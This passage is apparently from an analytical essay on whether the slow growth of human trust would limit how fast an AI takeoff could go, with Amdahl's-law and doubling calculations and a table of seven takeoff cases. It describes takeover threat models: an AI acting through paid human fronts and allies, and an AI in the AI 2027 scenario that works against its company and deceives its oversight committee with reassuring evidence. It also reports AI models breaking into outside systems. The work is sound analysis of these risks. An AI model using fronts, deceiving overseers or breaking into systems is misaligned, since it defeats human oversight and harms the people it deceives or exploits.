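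The tie is weakest if the AI controls the party whose name it uses. An AI with money could pay someone with a clean record to own a company and sign whatever the AI sent, much as piggybackers pay to be added to a stranger's credit card. A bank that checked the company's ownership would find a real person with a good credit history, but that person would not be supervising the AI.

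## What slow trust would do to the speed of an AI takeoff

A bank's refusal slows a takeoff only if the takeoff has to wait for the loan. According to premise 5, it does, because consequential deals lie on the critical path. The evidence on roses, dresses and credit scores can't show whether that premise is true, which depends on how much of a takeoff needs outsiders' consent and what else has to happen while they decide.

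### Six months out of twenty-four

*Amdahl's law* gives the gain from speeding up only part of a job. It is named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer helps less and less, because some steps of a program have to run one after another. If the part that nobody can speed up takes a fraction f of the original time, and everything else becomes k times faster, the whole job becomes

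1 / (f + (1 − f)/k)

times faster. However large k is, the gain can't exceed 1/f.

A company might need 24 months to develop a medical records system and get a hospital to install it. If it spends 18 of those months on the software and six on winning the hospital's trust, f is 0.25. An AI that does the software work 100 times faster would finish it in five and a half days, but the project would still take 6.18 months, a speedup of just under fourfold. Making the AI another ten times faster would save only five more days. If the hospital needed two months instead of six, the project would take 2.18 months with the original AI, a speedup of about elevenfold.

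Speeding up the project raises the share of its time spent winning the hospital's trust from a quarter to 97%. The company now has much more reason to shorten that step, and so does the hospital if its competitors already use the system, so six months may be a poor guide to how long hospitals would take to trust a system once software took days.

Doing both parts at once would save less than a week. Starting early would save much more. If the hospital already trusted the company when the project began, the whole project would take five and a half days.

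*Machines of Loving Grace*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a similar argument without the formula. Amodei expects that even very powerful AI would have to wait for the outside world, including "anything involving communicating with people", and that some major projects have a minimum duration that more intelligence can't reduce. He also lists human constraints, such as laws and people's reluctance to change their habits. But he thinks AI would find ways around many of these constraints over time, for example by helping to improve the clinical trial system. In Amdahl's law, this would reduce f. He rejects both the idea that AI would transform the world in days and the idea that social limits would leave it with little to add.

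### Waiting once or waiting every time

A takeoff would involve many projects, each building on the last. Five 24-month projects in a row would take people ten years. If an AI had to spend six months winning trust for each, it would need about 31 months. If the trust it won in the first carried over to the other four, it would need only seven months.

If trust has to grow with the stakes, it limits the rate of growth rather than causing a single delay. That limit may still allow fast growth. If customers double the stakes every 90 days, as in the earlier example, the stakes grow about sixteenfold in a year. The world economy, growing at 3% a year, takes about 23 years to double. The rule would slow only an AI that could otherwise grow faster than the rule allows. An AI that could double its business every 30 days, for example, would take three times as long to reach any given size.

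The limit is much tighter if customers fear that an AI would behave well only until the stakes were high enough to make cheating worthwhile. In Hua and Watson's model, stakes then have to grow more slowly than the interest rate, so at an interest rate of 10% a year a sixteenfold increase would take more than 27 years. The sceptic's case therefore depends heavily on whether lenders would treat AI more like an ordinary new customer or more like one who is likely to betray them.

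An AI could also build many relationships at once. If its first deal with each partner were worth $10,000 and the deal size doubled every 90 days, it would take about 3.7 years to reach $200 million with one partner. With 1,000 partners it would reach that total in 15 months, and with 20,000 it would start there. This works only if the partners don't share information, since together they would be giving a newcomer the chance to steal $200 million. It also requires deals that can be divided. A company that needs a whole power station can't easily buy a small piece from each of 20,000 owners.

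A takeoff might also make old records less useful. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could bring about a century of technological progress in a decade, while people and institutions kept working at much the same speed. A borrower's five-year credit history would then span as much technological change as 50 years did before. A bank might reasonably doubt that it still meant much, and have to refuse the loan or decide on thinner evidence. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry more about the second possibility, that people would make important decisions too quickly.

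### Research behind closed doors

Research inside an AI company needs little new trust from outsiders, at least while the company can use computers it already has. AI 2027, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, describes a takeoff that begins this way. A fictional company called OpenBrain has an AI that can do its best programmers' work by March 2027, and one far better than people at every mental task by December. In September, 300,000 copies of its best model are each thinking about 50 times as fast as a human. They speed up progress in algorithms only about fiftyfold because they have to wait for computing power to run experiments, not because a bank or supplier holds them back.

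The scenario is a forecast, so it can't show that research would go this fast. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by the same authors, compares the scenario with later events and estimates that they have moved at about 70% to 90% of its pace. If the same ratio held for the takeoff, the nine months from March to December would become 10 to 13 months.

Alexander's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (Astral Codex Ten) explains why the order matters. If AI had to automate chip factories before it could improve much further, builders and regulators would hold up each improvement, and takeoff could last decades. If it could improve mainly through better algorithms, it might become superintelligent in about a year, before the world outside the data centre had changed much. In that second case, Premise 5 would be false for the growth of AI's abilities but might still be true for the growth of its influence.

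The company's managers would still have to trust the AI enough to delegate to it. If a research team spends 5% of its time waiting for managers' approval, and AI makes the rest of its work 100 times faster, the team as a whole becomes only about 17 times faster. Removing the approvals would raise this to about 100. A manager who insisted on reading everything would give up most of the benefit, and might soon be replaced.

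The scenario's managers give in to this pressure. Researchers find signs that the AI is working against the company, but a rival is two months behind, and an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using the AI. The next model gets more autonomy by making sure the committee sees reassuring evidence. It behaves like the fraudster who pays every credit card bill on time, and the committee takes only months to trust it.

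Narayanan and Kapoor are much less worried about takeoff, but they recognise the same pressure in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that a human who has to approve every AI decision will either approve them without real scrutiny or lose out to a less safe competitor. They prefer monitoring, audits and limits on what the AI can access, which would take less of managers' time and let a company delegate without trusting the AI completely.

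### Chips, power and factories

An AI company that outgrows its computers needs chips, electricity, buildings and loans. The businesses that provide these often make long commitments, so trust is very important. But an established AI company already has suppliers, lenders and landlords, and its model can rely on the company's reputation with them.

Alexander expects superintelligent AI to get money because investors would want a share of the profits, and government support because no country would want to fall behind. He also expects it to get factories. He pointed out that in 2025 OpenAI was worth more than all the American car companies except Tesla combined, and he thought it could buy Ford. A buyer would get Ford's relationships along with its factories. But Ford's shareholders would have to accept an offer of shares, and competition authorities could take months to review the sale.

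His historical example is the bomber factory at Willow Run. The American government asked Ford to build it during the Second World War, and three years later it was producing a bomber an hour. AI 2027 argues that superintelligence could make a similar transformation in one year, though Astral Codex Ten admits to being sceptical. Ford needed three years even with almost unlimited money, government support and a customer that already knew it could run a factory. Where construction takes that long, winning trust may add nothing to the total time.

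For example, a lender might want to see 12 months of punctual payments before financing a second factory. If the first factory takes 18 months to build, the borrower can make those payments during construction. If robots cut construction to three months, the borrower has to wait another nine months after the first factory is finished before it can finance the second. Trust therefore becomes a more important bottleneck as AI speeds up everything else.

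Alexander also suggests that governments could set aside special economic zones, perhaps in deserts, where AI could build factories without the usual regulations. An AI would then need the trust of one government instead of many local officials. A government that feared a foreign rival might grant that trust quickly, but it could also change its mind and stop all work in the zones at once.

### Copies that already know each other

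AI systems that dealt mainly with each other might avoid much of the wait, especially if they were copies of one model. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes how this might work for *emulations*, software that imitates particular human brains. An owner could save one emulation, test its loyalty in staged situations, inspect its software, then run any number of copies with the same motives. Each copy would work only briefly before a fresh one replaced it, so its experiences would have little time to change its values. Shulman argued that these copies could cooperate without courts to enforce their promises. His later talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, applied similar reasoning to AI software.

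On this account, one long test could replace a separate track record for each copy. But the test would have to be very good, because a copy that expects to exist for an hour has no future business to lose, so only its values would keep it honest.

The economist Robin Hanson replied in the Overcoming Bias post *Shulman On Superorgs* that copies of an emulated worker given different jobs would adapt to them and might come to value different things, and that replacing them with fresh copies would throw away what they had learned. He thought property rights, contracts and trade could achieve most of the same gains more cheaply. He conceded that copies of one highly trained worker could coordinate somewhat more easily.

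Hanson's *The Age of Em* adds that emulations would usually be copied in whole teams. If a team had worked together for ten years, each new copy would start with ten years of familiarity. A human firm can't copy working relationships this way. But the copied team would know only its own members, and a supplier that had never dealt with it would still have to decide whether to ship on credit.

Identical software also doesn't guarantee honest dealing. In Lei and colleagues' simulated market, copies of GPT-4o cheated each other. Two copies with opposing instructions may have as much reason to cheat each other as two strangers. Copies are most likely to trust each other when they also work for the same owner, but departments of the same company already seldom ask each other for credit histories.

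Shulman described how different groups of copies could cooperate even if they distrusted each other. Each side would contribute members to a joint inspection team, which could look at everything but send only short, public messages. The inspectors would regularly be reset to an earlier saved state, so they couldn't carry secrets back to their own side. Two AI-run firms could use something similar to check each other's accounts and stock in an afternoon. Companies hesitate to let in competitors' auditors partly because human auditors can't forget what they have seen.

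### The case for decades

Narayanan and Kapoor reject fast takeoff and expect AI to transform the economy over decades. Trust is only one of the reasons they give in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Companies also have to turn AI models into useful products, workers have to change their habits, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so AI may have to learn it separately in each one. In dangerous work, AI has to do well on less critical tasks before anyone gives it important ones. They point out that a game-playing AI could become superhuman by practising against itself for a few hours, while self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because a mistake on the road could kill someone.

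The main historical example is electricity, which took almost 40 years after Edison's first central power station to show up in productivity statistics. Factory owners had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers before electric motors helped much. This is good evidence that a useful technology can spread slowly, but weak evidence about trust, since an owner who fully trusted electricity would still have had to make those changes.

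In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), Narayanan discussed the question with Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at Open Philanthropy. Cotra accepted that the last jobs to change might take a long time, because the most cautious doctors, lawyers and regulators would delay them. She was more concerned about where AI would first have explosive effects. An AI company could use its models almost entirely for further research, and criminals wouldn't wait for a regulator's approval. Narayanan replied that he expected the effect outside AI companies to be gradual, whatever happened inside them.

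Cotra then asked Narayanan what he would think if AI companies began letting AI lead teams, handle purchasing and move large amounts of money. He said this would be strong evidence and substantially change his views. According to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, AI already writes most of the code at major AI companies, but other programs and people can test code before anyone relies on it. Letting an AI move money takes more trust. Andon Labs' small businesses fall far short of what Cotra described.

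Narayanan and Kapoor argue in a later guide, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, that an AI can't remove outside obstacles by improving its own design. Their argument is less convincing where an established firm can sign for the AI. They acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, which AI 2027 predicts.

Recent adoption figures support the view that AI spreads unevenly and often superficially. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. By the third quarter of 2026, 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% used it daily, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026). A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman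 crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), only 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, no more than before.

These figures don't show how much of the delay comes from distrust. A roofer may have no use for AI because it can't carry tiles, and an office worker may use it every day but still check every word. The averages also hide large differences between industries. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI, which fits Cotra's point that the fastest users may matter more than the typical one.

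### Getting help without earning trust

The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligent AI that could make a fortune, manipulate people and break into computers around the world. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* summarises that argument and adds that AI might not need to be superintelligent. He estimates that a company that had just trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year. If the copies worked together against people, some could earn money by trading or inventing things, while others recruited human allies to rent property and servers for them and hold everything in the allies' names.

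Such allies would lend the AI their reputations without supervising it. The AI would need far fewer willing people than the thousands Timothy Lee thought a takeover required, at least until it wanted something it couldn't get with money and a clean record.

An AI that recruits allies would also need them to trust it. Karnofsky suggests that an AI might promise to treat its helpers well once it was in charge. No court would enforce that promise, and the helpers would find out whether it was true only when it was too late to act, so a sensible helper would ask to be paid in advance. Blackmail and deception don't require the helper's trust in the same way, but any victim might go to the police.

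Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. The persuasion experiments don't settle this, because they involved only small charity donations. *Some Thoughts on AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* questions a separate assumption of Karnofsky's, that the AI copies can coordinate smoothly. If they can't, several hundred million of them might be no more united than the same number of people.

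An AI that is willing to break the law can take what it wants without asking. The Claude models that broke into outside systems in 2026 did so without any relationship with their victims. Amodei expects a well-behaved AI to respect human constraints, and treats an AI that wouldn't as a separate problem. Slow trust would therefore delay an honest AI more than a dishonest one. It would still give some protection against theft, because a power station or a ten-year record of reliable deliveries is hard to steal.

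### Seven takeoffs compared

The doubling rule gives a rough idea of how much each shortcut could matter. This example assumes that research takes one year to produce superintelligence, roughly as Alexander expects, and that the AI then seeks influence. The takeoff ends when outsiders trust the AI with $1 trillion, or about 1% of annual world output. Partners start at $10,000 and double the stakes after each good deal, with a verification lag of 90 days.

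Reaching $1 trillion takes 27 doublings, or about 6.7 years, so an AI that starts alone would have a takeoff of nearly eight years instead of one. If partners quadrupled the stakes each time, it would need 14 steps, taking about three and a half years. The estimates leave out construction, which could add years to any of them. They also measure how long the AI takes to gain influence, although in every case it would be superintelligent after the first year.

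Borrowing and faster checking make the most difference. Trade among AIs helps little if the AI still needs outsiders for a tenth of its business, because reaching $100 billion in business with them takes only about three fewer doublings than reaching $1 trillion. An AI that needed nothing from outsiders wouldn't have to wait for their trust, but any AI needs someone to supply its electricity.

| Case | What changes | Wait for trust after the research | Length of takeoff |
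|---|---|---|---|
| No borrowing | The AI starts with one partner and no record | 6.7 years | 7.7 years |
| Trade among AIs | Outsiders have to trust the AI with only $100 billion | 5.9 years | 6.9 years |
| Many partners at once | The AI starts with 1,000 partners that don't compare notes | 4.2 years | 5.2 years |
| An early start | The AI's developer begins building the record five years before the research ends, and partners accept it for the new model | 1.7 years | 2.7 years |
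| Borrowing | The AI acts through a firm that outsiders already trust with $100 billion | 1 year | 2 years |
| Shorter lags | Partners can check each deal within a week | 6 months | 1.5 years |
| Borrowing and shorter lags | The AI acts through the same firm, and partners check within a week | 4 weeks | 1.1 years |
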